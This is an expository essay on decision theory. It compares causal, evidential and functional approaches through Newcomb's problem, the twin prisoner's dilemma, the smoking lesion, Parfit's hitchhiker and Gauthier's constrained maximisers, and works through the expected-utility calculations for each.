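# Must a choice make a difference to have value? Causal and logical dependence in decision theory

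## The question and the two cases that raise it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it wants and where it believes each option leads. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. For most choices, the competing theories recommend the same option. Since 1969, philosophers have argued about a small group of cases where the theories differ. In these cases, an agent's choice reliably matches something that the choice does not cause. The dispute rests on a principle that seems almost too obvious to state.

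According to the difference-making test, an option is better than another only so far as the outcome would differ between them. If a traveller will miss her train whether she runs or walks, catching the train gives her no reason to run. *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), which dates from 1972, treats deliberation as a comparison between what will happen if a person acts and what would happen if that person did something else. The test is also appealing in ethics. In setting up a puzzle about harms that many people do together, *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) states that consequentialism, the family of moral views that judge acts by their results, condemns an act only when the act makes a difference.

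Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, quote the philosopher Julia Nefsky's remark that people who object that an act "won't make any difference" mean that they see no point in doing it, not just that they have no obligation to. Gunnemyr and Touborg make this precise with a test they call whether-whether dependence, under which a person has a reason to do one thing rather than another if and only if which outcome occurs depends on which thing the person does. They think such dependence is sufficient for a reason but not necessary. If two engineers each press a button that would by itself shut down a failing reactor, neither press made a difference, yet both engineers seem to have had a reason to press.

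Matching choices raise a different problem, because it is unclear what would differ. McHugh (2024), in *An Analysis of Difference-Making*, spells the idea out literally, saying that a thing makes a difference when something holds if the thing is present that does not hold if it is absent. McHugh at first leaves the meaning of "if" open, so two different relations qualify. One event can make a difference to another just by raising its probability, or because the other would not have happened without it. Two people can therefore accept the same test but interpret "if" differently when they apply it.

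### Acts, probabilities and suppositions

The test applies to dispositions and policies as well as to single acts. An act is one thing done on one occasion, such as braking at this red light. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as a driver's tendency to brake at red lights. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, so a driver's policy also covers green, amber and broken signals. An act and the disposition behind it can have different effects, because other people often respond to what they think a person is like before that person acts.

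Agents seldom know what their options will lead to, so the theories work with probabilities. A probability is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and a utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who treats passing or failing as already settled, even though studying would make him more likely to pass. He reasons that studying is wasted effort either way and concludes that he should not study.

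Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical example of a similar student, who is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Her utilities are 1 for passing after study, −8 for failing after study, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

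Her 90% and 20% are probabilities under a supposition. In decision theory, a supposition involves imagining that one takes an option and applying a rule for what else changes and what stays fixed. Schwarz shows how much the rule matters with the example of supposing that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If one supposes this indicatively, one adds it to everything else one knows, including that Hitler never used such a weapon, and infers that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented it. Supposing it subjunctively means imagining that history ran as it did until 1944 and then changed just enough to give Germany the bomb, in which case Hitler would probably have used it.

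The student can ignore the distinction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that the rival theories agree when an act is correlated with exactly the events it causes.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma between twins does not meet that condition. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. Dollars stand for utility, and each twin cares only about her own payoff.

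| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent: $0; twin: $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent: $1,001,000; twin: $0 | $1,000 each |

The sums arise because each player either cooperates by sending the other a million dollars or defects by taking a thousand. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* (2021) presents the case in this form, with a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it that are far apart and receive identical inputs.

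Two programs can match in this way without influencing each other because each runs the same steps on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and smashing one would not change the other's display. Logical dependence is the relation between results that match because they come from the same or a related computation. Functional decision theorists call their version subjunctive dependence.

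How much difference the agent makes by cooperating depends on what we suppose about the twin. If the twin's choice stays fixed, switching from defecting to cooperating costs her $1,000 in either column of the table. If the twin switches too, because the twin reasons the same way she does, her payoff rises from $1,000 to $1,000,000. Both calculations are correct given their suppositions, and the difference-making test provides no way to choose between those suppositions.

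### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the other case in 1960, and Nozick (1969) brought it into philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and leaving the box empty otherwise. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents. Nozick stipulated only that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct; Yudkowsky and Soares put the predictor's accuracy at 99%. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two-boxing and 31% favoured one-boxing.

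Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two cases are the same problem, though their stories look rather different. In both, the agent can take a thousand dollars or leave it. She may also receive a million, and nothing she does now affects whether she will. The one apparent difference is the condition for receiving the million. In Newcomb's problem she gets it if someone predicted that she would leave her thousand, and in the Prisoners' Dilemma she gets it if the other prisoner leaves his.

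Lewis closed the gap by loosening what counts as a prediction. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about what the agent will do. It is enough that some process produces a result that could warrant a prediction, and that the million depends on that result. The main example is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of her predicament to see whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It might also be another person in the same position, such as the fellow prisoner. "The twin cooperates" and "the predictor foresaw one-boxing" therefore play the same part, and a single formula covers both cases.

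### The shift and its threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates on the supposition that the agent cooperates, and *q* the probability that the twin cooperates on the supposition that the agent defects. A cooperating agent gets $1,000,000 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. A defecting agent gets $1,001,000 with probability *q* and $1,000 otherwise, which amounts to a sure $1,000 plus a further million with probability *q*. So:

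Value of cooperating = *p* × $1,000,000

Value of defecting = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Subtracting, and writing Δ for *p* − *q*:

**Value of cooperating − value of defecting = Δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000**

The shift, Δ, is the amount by which the twin's probability of cooperating changes between the two suppositions. Cooperating is better when Δ exceeds 0.001, because the $1,000 the agent gives up is a thousandth of the million she might gain. The level of that probability doesn't affect which choice is better. If the twin cooperates with probability 0.9 whichever choice the agent supposes she makes, Δ is 0 and defecting is better by $1,000.

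Descriptions of these cases usually give a matching rate instead of *p* and *q*. If the twin matches the agent's choice with probability *r* whichever choice she makes, then *p* = *r* and *q* = 1 − *r*, so Δ = 2*r* − 1 and the threshold is *r* = 0.5005.

| Probability of a match (*r*) | Shift (Δ) | Cooperating minus defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | $199,000 |
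| 0.99 | 0.98 | $979,000 |
| 1 | 1 | $999,000 |

Lewis arrived at the same 0.5005 by averaging two figures that need not be equal: the agent's confidence in a match given that she takes the thousand, and her confidence in a match given that she leaves it. He concluded that an ordinary fellow prisoner, not much like the agent, could be reliable enough to raise the puzzle, so it needs neither a superhuman predictor nor an exact copy of her. Below the threshold, every party to the dispute would defect.

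The formula is this simple because defecting brings the same extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Schwarz instead uses a dilemma with prison terms. Both prisoners serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his silent partner serves eight. Confessing therefore saves one year if the partner stays silent and three if the partner confesses, so *p* and *q* matter separately. If the agent is 80% confident of a match either way, the expected sentence is 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 years for confessing.

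### One formula, different values of Δ

The derivation left open which rule of supposition determines *p* and *q*, and the general theory leaves the same question open. According to Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, most decision theories allow an option's value to be a weighted average, with each possibility weighted by its probability on the supposition that the agent takes the option. Decision theorists disagree about which probability that should be. James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, says the theories disagree "about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about what is valuable.

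Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would causally influence. One event causally depends on another if changing the second, while holding fixed everything outside its influence, would change the first or its chance of happening. Nothing in the agent's room influences the twin's room, so under CDT *p* and *q* are equal, Δ is 0, and defecting is better by exactly $1,000, even when the twin is a perfect copy.

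Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by how good an outcome she can expect, given that she does it. Its formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and P(O | A) is the probability of that outcome conditional on the act A, which equals P(O and A) divided by P(A). The division is undefined when P(A) is zero, so the formula covers only acts that the agent has not ruled out. EDT evaluates acts by evidential dependence, which holds when learning that the agent does the act changes the probability of something else, whether or not the act influences it. Kment works out Newcomb's problem for a predictor that is 99% reliable. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The shift formula gives the same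 difference of $979,000 for Δ = 0.98.

A theorist can also hold that not every correlation counts, but that the twin's choice still changes with the agent's because the two are logically dependent. If one computation produces both choices, then supposing that it has a different output changes the choice in both rooms, and Δ is 1 for an exact copy. EDT gives an exact copy the same Δ, so the two approaches differ only when a correlation doesn't come from a shared computation. The supposition is strange, however, because a deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so at least one of the two outcomes the agent is comparing could never have happened.

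## Causal dependence becomes the test, 1969 to 1999

In his 1969 paper, Nozick used Newcomb's problem to set two respected principles against each other. Under the dominance principle, an agent should prefer one option to another if it leads to a better outcome in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing dominates because it pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Under the other principle, the agent should maximise expected utility, which favours one-boxing by a wide margin when the probabilities are conditional on the act. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) points out that both arguments can't be right. Nozick tried the problem on friends and students, who split almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the other side was just being silly.

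Dominance reasoning was already known to fail when acts affect the states. A student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails is wrong, because studying affects whether he passes. Dominance therefore needs states that are independent of the acts, and the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in Schwarz's textbook shows that "independent" has more than one meaning. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's choice but not probabilistically independent of it, because her choice is evidence about what the predictor foresaw. Requiring causal independence leads to CDT, which recommends taking both boxes, while requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, which recommends taking one.

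To illustrate the causal side, suppose a friend can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will advise taking both boxes. The agent knows this without being told, so, Schwarz writes, she can follow the advice even if the friend doesn't exist.

EDT was attractive partly because probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas philosophers disagree about what causation is. Bertrand Russell even wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. But anyone who wanted the causal answer to Newcomb's problem had to include causation in the formula for expected utility.

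### The formulas of causal decision theory

Stalnaker proposed the first such formula in his 1972 letter:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, and "A > S" is the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain". Stalnaker replaced EDT's probability of S given A with the probability that this conditional is true. On his account, the conditional is true if S holds in the nearest possible world where the agent does A. Since her choice doesn't cause the prediction, the probability that the predictor would have foreseen one-boxing if she were to one-box is the probability that the predictor did foresee it. The same goes for two-boxing. Expected utility then agrees with dominance. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat mere evidence of a good state as a reason to act.

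Allan Gibbard and William Harper published and developed the idea in 1978. They called the quantity that EDT maximises "value", which measures how welcome the news of an act would be. They kept "utility" for the causal quantity, which measures how well the act promotes the agent's goals.

In both versions, the agent holds the past fixed up to the moment of choice. But English speakers also naturally reason backwards from a choice to its history, as in "If I took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it." Philosophers call such conditionals backtracking counterfactuals. Lewis said in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers rely only on ordinary, non-backtracking counterfactuals. If backtracking were allowed, Stalnaker's formula would favour one-boxing.

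The formula also assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone offering to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so this terrible bet has an expected utility of zero and looks acceptable.

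Lewis's 1981 version avoids this difficulty:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. A hypothesis can specify chances instead of definite results. In the coin example, the hypothesis gives heads a chance of one half if you bet, so the bet loses $99.50 on average. The agent uses the same probabilities for the hypotheses whichever act she is evaluating. Lewis insisted on P(K) rather than P(K | A), because the second would treat the act as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

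Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid unexplained counterfactuals. His formula divides the world into factors the agent can't influence (K) and factors she may influence (C):

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × U(C and K and A)]

The outer sum is over full specifications of everything outside her influence, which she holds fixed. The inner sum is over the act's possible outcomes given those factors. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is part of K, so she gives it the same weight whichever option she considers.

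Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce used a technique called imaging, which Joyce set out in a 1999 book. Conditioning on an act throws out every world where the agent does something else and scales up the worlds that remain. Imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded world to the world, or worlds, that would have been actual if she had done the act:

P^A(C) = Σ P(W) × W^A(C)

EU(A) = Σ P^A(W) × U(W)

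Here W^A(C) is the probability that C would hold if the agent did A, starting from world W. In each world, she holds fixed whatever her act would not have changed.

To illustrate the contrast, take an agent in the twin dilemma who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and who is 90% confident that her twin will choose as she does, whichever option she chooses. She now supposes that she cooperates.

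| World | Initial probability | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Agent cooperates, twin defects | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Agent defects, twin cooperates | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Under imaging, the 0.45 probability of "both defect" moves to the world where the twin still defects and only the agent's choice has changed. The twin's probability of cooperating stays at 0.5.

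A later version uses the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | do(A)) × U(O)

Pearl represents causal relations as arrows between variables. To evaluate do(A), one deletes every arrow that leads into the choice, sets the choice to A and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. The choice is then no longer evidence about its own causes, so supposing it gives the agent no information about a prediction that shares those causes. As Gallow notes, theorists who take this approach stipulate that every variable stays fixed except the choice and what the choice causally influences.

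These differences seldom affect the theories' advice. Armendt, who counted four versions of CDT, found them much alike in spirit but different in philosophically significant ways. Gallow proves that the formulas of Stalnaker, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce agree when each option would lead to a definite outcome and a few further assumptions hold. Which causal relation CDT needs became a separate dispute much later. Up to 1999, all of these theorists read the "if" in the difference-making test in broadly the same way, on which the outcome differs between two options only so far as the choice would cause the difference.

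### The twin dilemma under Lewis's formula

Two dependency hypotheses matter in the twin dilemma. On one, the twin will cooperate whatever the agent does. On the other, the twin will defect whatever she does. Hypotheses on which the twin's choice depends on hers get probability zero, because nothing passes between the rooms. Let *c* be her probability for the first hypothesis. Then:

EU(cooperate) = *c* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *c*) × $0 = *c* × $1,000,000

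EU(defect) = *c* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *c*) × $1,000 = *c* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Defecting is better by $1,000 for every value of *c*. If she is 99% sure that the twin will cooperate, cooperating is worth $990,000 and defecting $991,000. If she is 99% sure that the twin will defect, they are worth $10,000 and $11,000. Noticing that she is inclined to defect may change *c*, since it gives her a reason to expect the same of the twin, but both values then fall by the same amount and the difference is still $1,000.

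The result depends entirely on the zero. Lewis's hypotheses include only causal dependence, so what the agent knows about the twin's likeness to her can affect *c* but cannot make the twin's choice vary with hers.

### Why Lewis thought the two problems stand or fall together

Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, because the other prisoner can stand in for the predictor. His argument implies that nobody can consistently treat the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem differently.

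The stakes determine how closely the prisoners must match for the two conceptions of rationality to conflict. If *s* is the small prize divided by the large one, the conflict arises once average reliability exceeds (1 + *s*)/2. That threshold is 0.5005 for the usual thousand and million, but 0.55 if the small prize is a tenth of the large one.

Lewis therefore thought that people who cooperate with a similar partner share an opinion with people who leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem. People who defect and people who take both boxes, Lewis among them, also agree with each other. Some philosophers refused to learn anything from Newcomb's problem because it is so far-fetched, but Lewis replied that Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life.

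### The smoking lesion

Causal theorists found their most persuasive case in medicine. Tobacco companies once suggested that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a genetic condition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Philosophers usually turn the condition into a lesion and ask what a person who believes the story should do. Schwarz supplies utilities for someone who likes smoking a little and dreads cancer a great deal:

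| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Smoke** | 1 | −9 |
| **Don't smoke** | 0 | −10 |

Suppose her probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. The evidential expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. EDT, applied this way, implies that she should give up something she enjoys to avoid a bad sign. On the causal calculation, her probability of cancer is the same number *c* whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth 1 − 10*c* and not smoking is worth −10*c*, so smoking is better by 1. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke if she believes the story, so the case supports requiring causal dependence.

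Stalnaker's 1972 letter contains an early and more realistic variant. A man thinks it equally likely that a genetic disposition explains the correlation between smoking and cancer and that smoking causes cancer. With Schwarz's figures under both hypotheses, smoking is evidence for a 0.6 increase in the probability of cancer, but the man should expect it to cause an increase of only 0.3. CDT uses the 0.3 increase, which lowers his expected utility by 3 because cancer is a ten-point loss. That outweighs the 1 point he gets from smoking, so a causal theorist would quit too.

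Evidentialists reply that the numbers in the pure case misdescribe what the agent knows. If the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, she can notice the desire before she decides. Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 for people who feel the desire and 0.2 for people who don't, and that smoking adds no further evidence once she knows which group she is in. If she feels the desire, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8. If she doesn't, smoking is worth −1 and abstaining −2. EDT now recommends smoking in both cases, by the same margin of 1 as CDT. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire.

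The defence works only if the common cause acts through beliefs or desires that the agent can detect. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) describes a case where it doesn't. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but the lesion affects which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason their way to smoking, and people without it to abstaining. No tickle comes before the decision, so deciding to smoke is itself the bad news, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

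Two evidentialist philosophers had tried to rule such cases out. Arif Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also have to produce smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and it couldn't do that through a decision rule on which CDT and EDT differ. Ellery Eells argued that rational people use the same rule whether or not they have the lesion. Neal replies to Ahmed that we can imagine a population where everybody knows about the correlation. He replies to Eells that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show how long careful people can persist in mistakes about decision theory. The second reply is persuasive, since at least one side of that argument must be wrong. But Neal's version requires a much stranger lesion, and the near-universal judgment that one should smoke was about the ordinary kind. Neal has the same intuition about his own version but concedes that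 an evidentialist may not.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Most people who take one box leave with a million dollars, most who take both leave with a thousand, and everybody knows this in advance. If the point of a rational choice is to get what one wants, these results seem to show that taking one box is rational.

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already reached the same conclusion, that someone who predicts behaviour well can arrange for irrational people to do well. Schwarz compares the taunt to concluding that everyone should fly business class because business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers. In effect, a one-boxer who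 became a millionaire chose $1,000,000 over $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who got a thousand chose $1,000 over nothing.

One-boxers base the taunt on a comparison between people who faced different boxes, while two-boxers base the reply on a comparison of what one person could have got from the same boxes. Anyone who prefers the second comparison is already holding the contents fixed, and whether to do that is the point in dispute.

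Lewis saw this and called the exchange a standoff. He concluded that one-boxers need not even admit that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. If a predictor announces that the million will go to whoever makes the choice EDT advises against, then that choice becomes excellent news for an agent who believes the announcement, and EDT recommends it. EDT can't both recommend a choice and advise against it, so the case is contradictory. By EDT's standard, an irrational choice can be richly rewarded only if the reward is a surprise, and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know what to expect. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also argues that the taunt fails to resolve the debate.

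Two-boxers also object that evidential decision theory (EDT) can lose an agent money. In Schwarz's example, the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, and the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box before she chooses unless she pays £100,000. If an evidentialist sees the contents, she will take both boxes, whether or not the opaque one is empty. Before she sees them, that future act is evidence that it is empty, so she expects £51,000 if she refuses to pay. If she pays and takes one box, she expects £850,000 after the fee. Schwarz credits Skyrms with noticing that EDT therefore recommends paying to remain ignorant.

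### A predictor that could exist

Both sides had argued mostly about demons and superhuman beings. Neal, writing in August 2026, thinks this is why the debate has lasted 57 years. He describes a predictor who needs only survey data, money and a willingness to deceive people. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education or brain volume and learns how often members of each category take one box. To learn this, the predictor first has to run sham versions of the problem on people who believe the predictions are already good.

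In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belong to a category where 5% of people one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category where 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for about 14% of the larger one, chosen at random. These forecasts are right 77% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. That is well above the 50.05% accuracy beyond which EDT recommends one-boxing, so EDT and CDT conflict.

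The participant's own knowledge is harder to arrange. To face a real Newcomb problem, she must still believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to her after considering everything she knows about herself. Neal criticises a published story in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that her opaque box is empty. Evidentialists would then take both boxes too. Neal shows that the difficulty disappears if participants don't know their category, or know too little about the categories to tell them apart.

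His bridge from the lesion to Newcomb's problem is an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population and fills everybody's opaque box if most people would one-box. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A participant who begins with even odds and thinks herself typical will, on taking one box, become 80% confident that her box is full:

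(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore still favours one-boxing, but the taunt that one-boxers end up richer no longer works. If anyone gets the million, everyone does, so the two-boxers in any population leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to this case than to the standard problem, and that CDT is right to recommend defecting.

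Neal traces the intuition for one-boxing to uncertainty about causes. In the smoking case there are two possibilities, lesion or no lesion, and it is easy to see that smoking is better in both. In a realistic Newcomb problem, a person's choice and the forecast might be linked by her genes, her religion, the books she has read or even the climate of her city. Nobody can survey all the possibilities, and Neal suggests that people slip into what the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking", acting as though their choice could influence what is already settled. He argues that if a participant knew the exact causal links, taking both boxes would clearly be right. Since this is true for every possible set of links, taking both boxes is also right when she doesn't know which set is real.

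Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiments give the diagnosis some support. They told 40 people that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, and only about a dollar was at stake, so this was a weak test of what people would do for a million dollars. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, although they would have defected after learning either move.

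An evidentialist can accept this pattern and deny that it is a mistake. Ahmed answered an earlier argument of the same form by saying that learning the facts changes the problem. A person's choice is evidence about the million only until she learns what the box contains or what caused the forecast, so she may reasonably choose differently before and after. Neal finds this implausible, because it would have her pay $500 for a genetic test that reveals which forecast the predictor made, even though she will take both boxes whatever the result. His argument is strong against people who one-box because they can't picture the causes, but weaker against those who have pictured them and still think that a choice should count as evidence.

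Neal defends two-boxing except when the predictor is nearly perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that if the simulation is conscious, a person making the choice can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that CDT itself then recommends taking one box.

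## Judging dispositions by what they change, from 1984

Causal decision theory, as its founders stated it, evaluates one act at the moment of choice. But an agent's character also has effects, and these often begin before she acts, because other people respond to what they expect her to do. A disposition can therefore pass the difference-making test even when the act it leads to fails.

The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward to take him home, though he can't pay until they get there. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell, so she leaves him there.

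Decision theorists now call the case Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent is dying, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach the city. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she drives away, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. Suppose she is equally accurate about sincere and insincere promises, and a free rescue has a value of zero.

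| Agent's disposition | Chance of rescue | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| To pay | 0.99 | 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990 |
| Not to pay | 0.01 | 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000 |

The disposition to pay is better by $979,010, but the act of paying is worse by $1,000, because the agent is already safe when she reaches the cash machine and nothing she does there affects the rescue. The disposition to pay is better whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.025%, so this conflict arises even at accuracies far below 99%.

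EDT doesn't help the agent here, although it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. She knows she is in the city, so paying is no longer evidence about whether the driver will rescue her. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that followers of either theory can't honestly promise to pay if they can foresee what they would do.

A causal diagram makes the difference between the two evaluations clear. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) represents Newcomb's problem with one arrow from the agent's disposition to her act and another from her disposition to the prediction. Supposing an act, in Pearl's sense, deletes the arrow from the disposition to the act and leaves the prediction alone. One can use the same method to suppose a disposition D:

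EU(D) = Σ P(O | do(D)) × U(O)

The disposition causes both the act and the prediction, so changing the disposition changes both. This calculation uses only causal dependence, as ordinary CDT does, but the agent supposes a different disposition rather than a different act.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier built a theory of rational choice on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser does whatever has the highest expected utility at each choice. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as they would with any other disposition (quoted in Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*). He then claimed that acting on a rational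 disposition is rational.

Whether constraint pays depends on how well people can read one another. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being the victim. Half the population are constrained maximisers. Let *m* be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *f* the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other meetings, both players defect. So:

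Expected payoff of a constrained maximiser = 1 + 0.5*m* − 0.5*f*

Expected payoff of a straightforward maximiser = 1 + *f*

Constrained maximisation is better if *m* is more than three times *f*. If *m* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.35 and straightforward maximisers average 1.2. If *f* rises to 0.4, the averages are 1.25 and 1.4, so straightforward maximisation is better.

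Gauthier also had to say what terms a constrained maximiser should accept. According to *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021), he distinguished between people who cooperate on any terms better for them than universal non-cooperation and people who cooperate only on terms that are nearly optimal and fair. He thought the first group would often lose out, so he reserved the name "constrained maximiser" for the second. If someone can't benefit from constraint because she is bad at detecting insincerity, Gauthier blamed her failure to develop that skill, not the constraint. But this makes his conclusion conditional, because by his own criterion a person surrounded by excellent liars should be a straightforward maximiser, at least until she gets better at spotting them.

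Greene restates Gauthier's proposal as the claim that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. A further difficulty, Greene points out, is that Gauthier never specified which earlier time counts. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where a plan to take one box is best before the prediction and a plan to take two is best after it.

In 1993, Gauthier retreated to the view that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed to it. The hitchhiker should still pay, since losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. But someone whose threat has failed shouldn't carry it out if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Greene objects that the revised theory works for assurances but not for threats, because other people can foresee that the agent will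 back down.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher tried to repair Gauthier's original theory. He evaluates dispositions from a "critical point", the last time before the choice when the agent would naturally have had an opportunity to shape them. In Newcomb's problem, this point must come before the predictor fills the boxes, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Fisher conceded that appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer his theory to CDT, but he argued that it better serves the purposes for which people ordinarily use the idea of rationality. The critical point specifies when to evaluate dispositions, which Gauthier's theory had not done, though "naturally" leaves some room for judgment about when that point occurs.

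### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

Parfit agreed that the hitchhiker would do better with a different disposition, but he denied that this makes paying rational. He was criticizing the self-interest theory, which tells each person to make her own life go as well as possible. Robert Merrihew Adams explains in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (1989) that Parfit thought this theory indirectly self-defeating, because being disposed never to deny oneself is often worse for a person. Parfit did not think the theory therefore fails in its own terms, because it can consistently advise someone to acquire a disposition that will lead her to act irrationally.

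He illustrated the point with an armed robber who threatens to harm a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily so irrational that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational because it removes the robber's reason to carry out the threat. If Gauthier's step from dispositions to acts were valid in general, the man's ravings under the drug would also be rational, a conclusion nobody would accept.

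The forum post *Desirable dispositions and rational actions* applies this distinction to the one-boxers' taunt. A two-boxer who sees a newly rich one-boxer wishes she had had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her. She doesn't envy the one-boxer's choice, because faced with the same boxes she would still take the extra thousand. Someone can reward a disposition without making the resulting acts any more reasonable.

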